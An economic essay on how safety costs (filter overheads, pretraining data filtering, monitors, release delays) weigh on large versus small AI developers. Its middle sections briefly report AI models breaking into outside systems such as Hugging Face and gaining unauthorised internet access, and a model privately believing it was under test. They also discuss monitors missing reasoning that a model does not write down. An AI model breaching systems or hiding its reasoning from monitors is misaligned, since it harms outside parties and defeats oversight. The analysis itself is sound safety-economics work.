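An extra per-unit cost does less harm under Cournot competition than it would if customers bought whichever of two identical products was cheaper. In that case, two firms with equal costs would have to cut their prices to 4, the cost of production. A firm with an extra cost of 0.6 couldn't charge less than 4.60 without losing money, so its rival could charge 4.59 and take every customer. Even an extra cost of 0.02 would lose the firm the whole market, provided its rival had enough chips to serve everyone.

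A firm that bears a per-unit cost alone loses less profit when its product differs from its rival's. Suppose each unit the rival sells lowers the firm's price by only half as much as one of the firm's own units does. If only the firm bears the 0.6 per-unit cost, it loses 25% of its profit and the rival gains 7%, compared with 36% and 21% for identical products. If the products didn't compete at all, the firm would still lose 19% because its customers would buy less at the higher price, but the rival would gain nothing. Even that loss would be small if the firm's customers were so loyal that they hardly reacted to price.

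### Do customers switch between models?

In 2025, most customers didn't seem to choose models on price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied sales through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one connection (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones that did equally well on tests, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. On Microsoft's cloud, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use.

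Nagle and Yue (2025) found much the same on OpenRouter, where closed models kept about 80% of tokens despite costing six times as much as open ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, reports that companies with critical tasks pay high prices for quality, while hobbyists and people running automated pipelines look for cheap models.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond to price when several companies host the same open-weight model. A host that charged 1% more had about 1.1% less use. That is a surprisingly small response for an identical product, and probably too small as a long-run estimate. If customers were this insensitive to price, a host would maximise its profit by charging about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe when it competes with 20 others. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary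 and short-run.

Customers moved quickly for quality. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all use, and none had existed that February. Many of these moves were between versions from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, most of the use it gained came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a developer at the top of the market, a safeguard that makes answers worse may therefore be riskier than one that adds 1% to the price.

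By mid-2026, price mattered more. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that rising bills were pushing companies towards cheaper models. Forkast, citing CNBC, reported that Chinese models accounted for 46% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80% and the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%, but kept the price of Sol, its best model, the same.

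OpenAI also ran a temporary discount on OpenRouter, which brought the total price cut to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that Luna's daily use rose 13.8-fold and Terra's 5.6-fold, while use of the undiscounted Sol rose only 11%. About three-quarters of the share that Luna and Terra gained came from other developers' models. Roughly 32% of customers who used Luna or Terra during the discount were still using one of them in the six days after it ended, though Luna's list price was still far below its original level.

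Price cuts of 60–90% are weak evidence of how customers would react to a safeguard that adds a few percent. A closer example is the programmer Willison (2026), who moved a demonstration website from a Google model to Luna when the price cut made Luna about 20% cheaper. The developer in the earlier example spends half its revenue on inference, so passing on the whole cost of a 20% overhead would raise its prices by 10%, and passing on a 1% overhead would raise them by 0.5%.

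A demonstration site can easily switch to another model, and so can almost anything on OpenRouter, which had just under 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it. A bank that has spent months testing a model for its own use would probably accept a larger price difference before switching. A per-unit cost seems most dangerous at the cheap end of the market, where customers watch prices most closely and the same filter is a larger percentage of the cost of running the model.

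### When there aren't enough chips

So far we have assumed that a developer can cover a 1% safety overhead by buying 1% more computing power. During a shortage, it may have to use computing power that would otherwise serve paying customers.

The developer in the earlier example spends $100 million a year on inference and has $200 million in revenue. If it has spare chips, a 1% overhead costs it $1 million. If it can't get more chips and customers already use all it has, it can serve only 1/1.01 as much as before and loses about $2 million in revenue. A 20% overhead would cost $20 million with spare chips and about $33 million without. For small overheads, the cost without spare chips is about the cost with them multiplied by the revenue per dollar of inference, which is $2 here.

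For Anthropic, the multiplier could be larger. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. If half of that spending went on serving customers, which is only a guess, a 1% overhead would cost about $50 million a quarter if Anthropic had spare chips to absorb it, or up to $166 million in lost sales if it didn't. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a developer can cut its least valuable use first, and a subscriber who reaches a usage limit has already paid.

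Chips were short for much of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though it called the estimates highly uncertain. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, quoted by Nick Patience, 62% of companies that used Claude said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

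A shortage also limits what a rival can gain. If the two firms in the earlier example have each already paid for chips that can produce only 1.5 units, the price is 7 and each earns 4.5. When one firm adds the 15% overhead, its chips produce only 1.3 units and its profit falls by 25%. That loss is more than the extra chips needed to maintain its output would have cost at the normal price. The rival can't expand to serve the customers the first firm turns away, so it gains only from the higher price, and its profit rises by about 7%.

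The shortage may now be easing. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that rents for Nvidia's top chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, replied that only small clusters were getting cheaper and that rents for large, well-connected ones were still rising.

Small developers had been paying more than large ones to rent chips. Large laboratories and cloud companies could borrow more easily, and their contracts of up to five years took almost all the new capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX then cut the rent it charged for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid. At the old rent, a safeguard that took an hour of chip time cost a small developer at least a quarter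 more than it cost those two companies. A larger developer can therefore pay less per unit, even though it can't spread a per-unit cost over more use as it can a fixed cost.

### How cheap chips can hide a safety cost

A developer with low production costs can bear a safety cost and still look competitive. Suppose one of the two firms owns efficient chips that cut its production cost from 4 to 3.4 per unit. Adding the safeguard at 0.6 per unit brings its total back to 4, the same as its rival's. Each firm sells 2 units and earns a profit of 4, so an outsider would see no sign of a handicap.

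Without the safeguard, though, the firm would sell 2.4 units and earn 5.76. The safeguard costs it 1.76, which uses up the advantage its chips gave it. The firm with ordinary chips lost less, 1.44, because its business was smaller.

Better software can hide a safety cost in the same way. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that engineering work had cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. After such a cut, a developer could add a safeguard with a 25% overhead and return to its original serving cost (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). But if its rivals find the same savings and skip the safeguard, the developer has a 25% cost disadvantage.

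Google designs its own AI chips, while Anthropic rents most of its capacity. In October 2026, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Patience points out that this dependence gives the big cloud companies considerable influence over Anthropic's costs. Google and SpaceX, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, also sell rival models, so some of what Anthropic spends on running safeguards goes to its competitors.

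Using an owned chip still has a cost, however. If Google could rent a chip to someone else for $10 an hour, each hour of filtering on it costs Google $10 in lost rent, whatever it paid for the chip.

### Does size help against a rival of the same size?

The largest developers compete mostly with one another. If OpenAI and Google can both spread their costs over huge numbers of customers, size may not protect either of them from the other.

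In the model, a per-unit safety cost puts a developer well behind an equally large rival that doesn't pay it, but a fixed cost does so only if both firms are small. Suppose two firms compete in the same 50 markets and only one pays for safety. With a per-unit cost of 0.6, the careful firm earns 128 and its rival 242. With a fixed cost of 1.44, the careful firm earns 198.56 and its rival 200. If both firms had only one market, the same fixed cost would leave the careful firm with 2.56 and its rival with 4.

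This protection fails if the fixed cost grows as fast as the firm. A safety programme 50 times as expensive would take 72 of the large firm's 200, which is 36% again. The model also assumes that the rival does nothing useful with the money it saves. If the rival spends that money on improving its AI, it can win customers, though 0.72% of profit wouldn't fund much improvement. The danger is greater if the safety work takes chips or researchers that money can't quickly replace.

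The leading developers also have smaller rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that many uses, including programming, health and marketing, were about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal firms, but the leading AI model differed from one use to another. In the economic model, a large firm that alone bears the per-unit cost of 0.6 loses the same 36% whether it faces one giant in all 50 markets or a different small firm in each. A small company that hosts an open-weight model without a filter can therefore hurt the large firm as much in that market as a giant could, as long as it can get enough chips and its model is good enough.

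## Can a developer turn a per-unit cost into a fixed one?

A developer can sometimes pay for research once to lower a cost that it would otherwise incur on every use. Anthropic did this when it replaced filters that added 23.7% to the cost of inference with a system that adds about 1%. The research was a fixed cost, while the total saving grows with use.

Suppose the research cost $50 million, an invented figure. To recover that within a year by saving 22.7% of its inference bill, a developer would need an annual bill above about $220 million. The developer from the earlier example, with a bill of $100 million, would need about 2.2 years, or 1.6 years if its bill doubled in the second year. If Anthropic spent $5 billion on serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, as guessed earlier, it would recover the $50 million in about four days.

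Each further cut is harder to justify because there is less overhead left to remove.

| Overhead before and after | Saving, as a share of the inference bill | Annual bill needed to recover $50 million in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% to 1% | 22.7% | $220 million |
| 5% to 1% | 4% | $1.25 billion |
| 1% to 0.5% | 0.5% | $10 billion |

### Do larger firms do more cost-cutting research?

Economists distinguish *process* research, which makes an existing product cheaper to supply, from *product* research, which creates something new to sell. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy and Dyèvre give the example of a way to cut the cost of making each car by $1. It is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell 10,000 cars, and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million.

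*Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) builds a model on this idea. A process improvement is hard to sell separately and brings in few new customers, so its value depends mostly on how much the firm already produces. A new product can attract new customers, so its value depends less on the firm's current size.

Suppose half of a firm's existing sales would switch to a new product, which would also bring in 10 million units of new sales. A firm that sells 10 million units could apply a process improvement to all 10 million, or sell 15 million units of the new product. A firm that sells 1 billion units could apply the improvement to all 1 billion, or sell 510 million units of the new product. If both firms divide their research budgets in proportion to these volumes, the small one spends 40% on process research and the large one 66%. The process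 share levels off at 67% as firms grow larger.

To test the prediction, Cohen and Klepper used patents that the economist F. M. Scherer had sorted by business unit. Scherer counted a patent as a process innovation if the industry that invented it was also the one that would use it. *Do Large Firms Pursue More Process Innovation?* (Koo and Cozzarin, 2021) reports that the share of process patents tended to rise with firm size, but only weakly. Patents are also a rough measure, since companies keep many process improvements secret.

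Some later tests found the same pattern, some found none, and one German study found the opposite. Koo and Cozzarin used 5,077 responses from two mandatory surveys of Canadian manufacturers. The prediction held for manufacturing as a whole but had only weak support within separate industries, where the theory is supposed to apply. Clancy and Dyèvre cite two American studies, one of patents and one of research spending, in which larger firms did proportionally more process research.

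The theory seems to fit AI safeguards fairly well. Few customers would choose a model because its filter had become cheaper to run, so most of the benefit is the saving on usage a developer already has or soon expects. A start-up that expects to grow tenfold therefore has more reason to do the research than you would guess from its current bill.

Cost spreading may also explain why large firms get fewer innovations per research dollar, a pattern economists had often read as a sign that size was no advantage in research. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) showed that a simple cost-spreading model can account for it. A large firm keeps funding projects after a small one would stop, because even a modest improvement is worth a lot when applied to all its output. In the table above, only a developer with a very large inference bill would pay $50 million to cut the overhead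 from 1% to 0.5%.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also build some of its safeguards into the model. If it filters most material about biological weapons out of the training data, the model should learn little about them, and the developer pays for the filtering once, however many people use the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off a runtime classifier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data curation the leading safeguard to apply before such a model exists.

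In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of filtering training data. Their pipeline first searched every document for a list of biological terms. Documents with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it flagged as dangerous.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 an hour. Training a model ten times larger on the same data would take about ten times as much computing power, but the filtering would take the same amount, so its share would fall to about 0.08%. These figures don't include the staff who built the pipeline.

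The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no clear loss elsewhere. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, while previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred.

Other experiments used different filters:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering at Anthropic cut a model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance. Their most accurate classifier on test examples was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller one.
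- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30.
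- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. This is about 2% more steps. At one billion parameters, restoring the model's medical knowledge took 20 times as much retraining data as it did after filtering alone.

In the last two studies, the methods worked better on larger models, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a far more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. We also don't know what filtering costs the leading developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents they publish with their models often leave out how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering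 took.

Filtering is also less durable than it might seem from the 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that further training could restore the lost ability for under $100 of computing time, and estimated that the same was true of the *Deep Ignorance* models. An attacker would still need suitable data and some skill. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the harder part, since even their fairly harmless research dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

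A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A developer whose model can search the web would therefore probably still need a runtime classifier, and data filtering would be an additional cost.

### Can interpretability research produce cheap monitors?

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is another fixed cost that can lower a per-unit one. It can lead to cheap monitors like the activation probes described earlier. It might also let the developer avoid the monitorability tax, the extra cost of using a smaller model that reasons at greater length.

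*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team was turning towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey reports that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

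Some of these tools are expensive to run. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. But the copy that writes the descriptions is as large as the original model, so describing the activations at every token would cost many times more than generating the original answer.

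A developer can avoid running an expensive tool on everything by running it on a sample and training a cheap classifier to imitate it. Rathi and Radford did this for their training data. Their interpretability tool could recognise medical concepts in the activations of a nine-billion-parameter model, but it would have cost too much to run on all the data, so they used it to label a small set of documents. They then trained a much smaller classifier on about eight million of the labelled tokens and ran it on the rest of the data. The same approach could make a runtime monitor cheaper, as long as the small classifier keeps enough of the original's accuracy.

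### Spending heavily on a few actions

A safeguard that costs 100 times as much as the action it checks is too expensive to run on every action, but running it on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the total cost (0.001 × 100 = 0.1). For an action that costs five cents in computing, the safeguard could cost $5, enough for six minutes of a human reviewer's time at $50 an hour.

This is still a per-unit cost, and making it affordable requires a fixed investment in a very accurate detector of risky actions. Suppose 1,000 of every million actions are risky. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would send 950 risky actions and 9,990 harmless ones to the safeguard. The overhead would be about 109%, compared with 10% for a perfect detector, and 50 risky actions would still go unchecked. To keep the overhead below 20%, the detector could wrongly flag only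 about one in a thousand harmless actions.

A developer can make detection easier by limiting where risky actions can happen. For example, it might let an AI agent write and test code freely but route every release to customers through one checkpoint. An expensive safeguard then only has to cover the checkpoint. This works less well when the harm comes from many steps that each look harmless, such as an attack spread over several conversations.

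The cost also depends on what customers do. If 5% of a security company's requests count as risky, the same safeguard adds 500% overhead. A small developer that specialises in such work could therefore have a much larger overhead than a general-purpose rival, even with an equally good detector.

### What can small developers borrow or buy?

A small developer doesn't have to pay for all of this research itself. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are safety classifiers that anyone can download, and the UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing models. These free tools reduce the fixed cost of building safeguards and tests. The developer still pays to run them, and a separate classifier that reads every message can easily add 25% to the cost of serving a small model.

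Researchers also give away much of the work described above. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and filtered models but withheld the material they had filtered out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and finished tools for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did the same for a method of reading the concepts a model is using.

Like a probe, a finished tool of this kind works on only one model. A small developer that builds on a popular open model may therefore get its interpretability tools for free, while one that trains its own model has to adapt them.

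The choice of model matters for data filtering too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that safety training and data curation require substantial computing power, large datasets and access to the training process. Even if the filter itself is cheap, a company that adapts someone else's finished model can't remove anything from the original training data, but it can start from a model whose data was already filtered. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the dangerous knowledge didn't return, so a company could probably adapt such a model to its own business without undoing the safeguard.

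Shared training-data filters could help smaller developers that train their own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filters that keep weapons-related content out of training data among its priorities. But publishing a detailed filter may show attackers what to look for or how to get past it.

A developer can also pay another company to filter its messages, but then it pays for every message. For example, a filter might cost $2 million a year to build and maintain, plus 0.1 cents per message to run, while a supplier might charge 0.3 cents per message.

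| Messages a year | Own filter | Bought filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $2.1 million (2.1 cents each) | $0.3 million (0.3 cents each) |
| 1 billion | $3 million (0.3 cents each) | $3 million (0.3 cents each) |
| 10 billion | $12 million (0.12 cents each) | $30 million (0.3 cents each) |

Buying suits the smallest developer here, because the supplier spreads the $2 million over many customers. It cuts that developer's disadvantage against the largest one, which runs its own filter, from nearly two cents per message to 0.18 cents. But the remaining gap won't shrink with growth unless the developer negotiates a lower price or builds its own filter. Also, an outside supplier usually can't use a cheap activation probe.

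### Costs that research doesn't remove

Some per-unit costs exist because a request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. Removing hacking from the training data would stop the model from helping either of them, and each engineer who got a worse answer would bear part of the cost. For this reason, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats offensive and defensive hacking as an open problem for data filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. That would restore the engineer's answers, but the developer would have to check who its customers are and maintain two models.

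Filtering training data also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can stop a model from learning precise scientific facts, which come from a small part of the data, but can't stop it from being rude or willing to help with harmful requests. A model needs no specialist knowledge to be rude, so a developer has to limit such behaviour through other training and checks while people use the model.

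Human review is also hard to turn into a fixed cost. Better classifiers can reduce the number of alerts, but somebody still has to spend a few minutes on each one that remains. Having an AI model do the first review would be cheaper, but every alert would still cost something.

Even successful research may need to be repeated, because attackers look for ways around whatever a developer builds. If the $50 million filter in the first example worked for only six months and then had to be replaced at the same cost, the developer would need an inference bill of about $440 million a year to break even, twice as much as before.

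## What does a delayed release cost, and does size help?

Research on a better safeguard takes time as well as money. If a model's release has to wait for it, the developer incurs a delay cost, which Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. This cost occurs once per release, but a developer with 100 times the revenue loses roughly 100 times as much. It is therefore neither a fixed nor a per-unit cost, and it takes about the same share of revenue from large and small developers.

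Making a safeguard cheaper to run doesn't shorten the delay either. A filter that isn't ready can hold up a launch for a month, even if it adds only 1% to inference costs.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October 2026 that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the weights against theft. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), the company didn't name the model, give the dates, or say whether the launch would also be delayed.

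In what may be the same delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

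Postponing a training run costs little in sales until the model would have gone on sale, months later. The release may be delayed by less than six weeks if the early alignment work saves time before then.

A developer that holds back a finished model immediately loses sales. Amodei said Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model during testing. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him calling such delays "costly" without giving a figure.

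Anthropic partly delayed the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, offering it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. These organisations used the model to secure their software. They could buy it at five times the price of Opus, according to Research & Development World, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Other customers waited about two months for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra filters. Safety may not account for all the lost sales, because Fortune (2026) suggested in April that Mythos might also be too expensive to sell at scale.

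OpenAI's pauses interrupted work on future models. On 18 August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Anthropic also interrupted some of its riskier reinforcement learning after its models got into outside systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry credited the summer pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow development.

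### What a month might cost

Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, so we can learn little from the warning about the size of the loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he gives no numbers either.

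A rough estimate of what a delay costs can start from Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion from the company's amended prospectus, or about $5.65 billion a month. Anthropic told investors that more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months.

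Many customers would have kept using an older version during a delay, so the delay wouldn't necessarily cost it 80% of its revenue. Suppose a new model would have raised revenue by 20%, and a month's delay permanently loses half of that increase and postpones the other half. Both figures are guesses. A bank that wants the new model to rewrite an old program can wait and pay a month later, so that revenue is only postponed. A lawyer who would have used the model every day won't do twice as much work the following month, so that revenue is lost.

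| | Anthropic | Developer a hundredth its size |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue a month | $5.65 billion | $56.5 million |
| Extra revenue from the new model | $1.13 billion | $11.3 million |
| Postponed | $565 million | $5.65 million |
| Lost | $565 million | $5.65 million |
| Loss, as a share of a month's revenue | 10% | 10% |
| A $25 million testing programme, as a share of a month's revenue | 0.4% | 44% |

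The loss is the same share of revenue for both developers because revenue cancels out:

loss as a share of a month's revenue = months of delay × increase from the new model × share of the increase lost

Here that is 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If no customer would have spent more on the new model, the loss would be zero. If Anthropic had been unable to release any of its recent versions and all their users had gone elsewhere, it would have lost over $4.5 billion a month.

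The share lost depends partly on whether the next model is delayed too. If a model would have been the developer's best for six months, releasing it a month late cuts that to five months when its successor still arrives on time. If the successor is also a month late, the model gets its full six months, but the developer's whole schedule is a month behind.

A month's delay is expensive for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or about 13.6% a month. If all of that growth had depended on new models, releasing them a month late would have cut revenue by 12%, or about $680 million a month, for as long as growth continued at that pace. Some of the growth would surely have happened without them. On the same assumption, a start-up whose revenue doubles every quarter would lose 21%, so a small developer can lose a larger share of its revenue than a big one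 because it is growing faster.

A developer can sometimes avoid a delay by accepting another safety cost, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a crude biology filter. Suppose a crude filter's false refusals cost 3% of each month's revenue, and waiting a month for a precise filter costs 10% of a month's revenue. Launching with the crude filter is then cheaper if the developer can replace it within about three months.

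Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's postponement. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them.

### Where size helps

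A large developer can more easily survive the wait. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, so it could have covered expenses at that rate for about two years with no revenue.

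Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises that before approving a launch, companies work out what a 90-day delay would do to them, including which computing bills would continue and what they would still owe customers. At the rate in the table, 90 days would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion, a little over 1% of the money it had available. A start-up with $25 million in the bank, nothing yet to sell and spending of $10 million a month would run out of money after about 75 days.

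Established developers also have older models to sell. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), so it had new products on sale while it postponed the next training run. The table assumes the small developer has older models too. If it has only one older model, and customers are already leaving, a delay will cost a larger share of its revenue. Even a large developer can't rely on its older models for long, when versions less than six months old bring in most of its revenue.

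Chips that would have trained the delayed model may also be useful elsewhere. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the postponement. In the third quarter, Anthropic had spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost it much more than long-term ones. If it can use some of the idle training chips to serve customers, it can rent fewer at short notice and recover part of the cost of the delay. A small developer that has booked chips for a single training run may have no other use for them.

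More staff can shorten the delay itself. Suppose a model needs 60 person-weeks of testing, plus four weeks of work that can't be split up, such as retraining a filter and then attacking it. A team of six needs 4 + 60/6 = 14 weeks, while a team of 30 needs 4 + 60/30 = 6 weeks. The testing takes the same labour either way, but the smaller team's model comes out eight weeks later. Hiring more testers can't cut the delay below four weeks. During its postponement, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building and running models to safety and security work, which is more engineers than many small developers have in total.

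A large developer also has more reason to pay for faster testing. In the example, a week's delay costs Anthropic about $130 million and the small developer about $1.3 million. A $10 million system that shortened testing by a week would pay for itself on Anthropic's next release, but the small developer would need eight releases to recover the money.

### When customers don't wait

Size doesn't stop customers from moving to a rival's newer model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The cost of a delay can therefore rise sharply from one week to the next. If a developer expects to release its model five weeks before a rival, a four-week delay still leaves it first. A six-week delay gives the rival a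 week with the better model on sale, and some customers may switch and stay.

Customers who never come back can cost a developer more than the delay itself. Suppose 2% of a developer's revenue moves permanently to a rival. Anthropic would lose $113 million a month, and a developer a hundredth its size would lose $1.13 million. Over a year, either would lose 24% of a month's revenue, compared with the 10% lost from the one-month delay.

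Anthropic's own figures suggest that a large developer's growth can slow quickly. Its quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 144% a quarter is hard to sustain in any case, but Mowshowitz partly blames models that compared poorly with rivals'. A delayed release did not cause this slowdown, but a delay could also leave a developer with models that compare poorly.

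A developer loses more progress to a delay when its models are improving faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that loses six weeks of development loses about as much progress as it would have lost in 12 weeks the year before.

Delaying internal use can also slow progress, because developers use their latest models to help build the next ones. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model this way. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the company would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of work at its old speed. Amodei has proposed that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, in which case a company would lose six to nine days on the same assumption. A small developer would lose the same number of days if the new model sped up its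 research by the same amount.

A delay does less commercial harm if rivals also wait. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic then postponed a training run by itself, but Amodei is also asking for laws that would make other developers hold back models with inadequate safeguards. If all the leading US developers waited six weeks, their ranking would stay the same, and customers would have no newer American model to switch to. Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, would still have six weeks to catch up.

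## What happened to small and large firms under rules in other industries?

Most of the comparisons so far rest on economic models or invented figures, because few AI safety rules are old enough to have visibly changed a market. Cement makers, drug companies and banks have faced costly rules for much longer. Economists have compared how small and large firms in these industries fared, and in some cases we can use their figures to separate fixed costs from per-unit costs.

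### Cement plants

In 1990, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Existing cement plants now needed operating permits, and anyone building a new plant first had to pay for extra environmental certification and testing. Regulators took 12 years to finalise the limits on newly covered pollutants, so in the 1990s the law raised fixed costs but not the cost of making each ton of cement.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated the effect of regulation using two decades of data on US plants and a model of when firms enter a market, expand or leave. He inferred the cost of entry from firms' behaviour, reasoning that if they stay out of a market that looks profitable, entry must be expensive. The average cost of entry rose 22%, from about $183 million before 1990 to $223 million afterwards. Production costs did not change significantly.

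Ryan then simulated a typical regional market that starts with two firms and has room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the market had four firms 40% less often, and the price of cement rose from about $67 to $68 a ton. The larger of the two established firms gained about $33 million in long-run profit, or 6%, though the margin of error was wide. Its operating permit cost only $5–10 million by industry estimates, so the law probably left that firm better off. Ryan estimated that buyers and producers nationwide lost a combined total of at least $810 million, not counting the benefits of cleaner air.

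The rise of about $40 million in the cost of entry is much larger than the $5–10 million that industry sources expected the new certification to add to the cost of a plant. Ryan compared the years before and after 1990, so his estimate may include the effects of other things that discouraged building in the 1990s.

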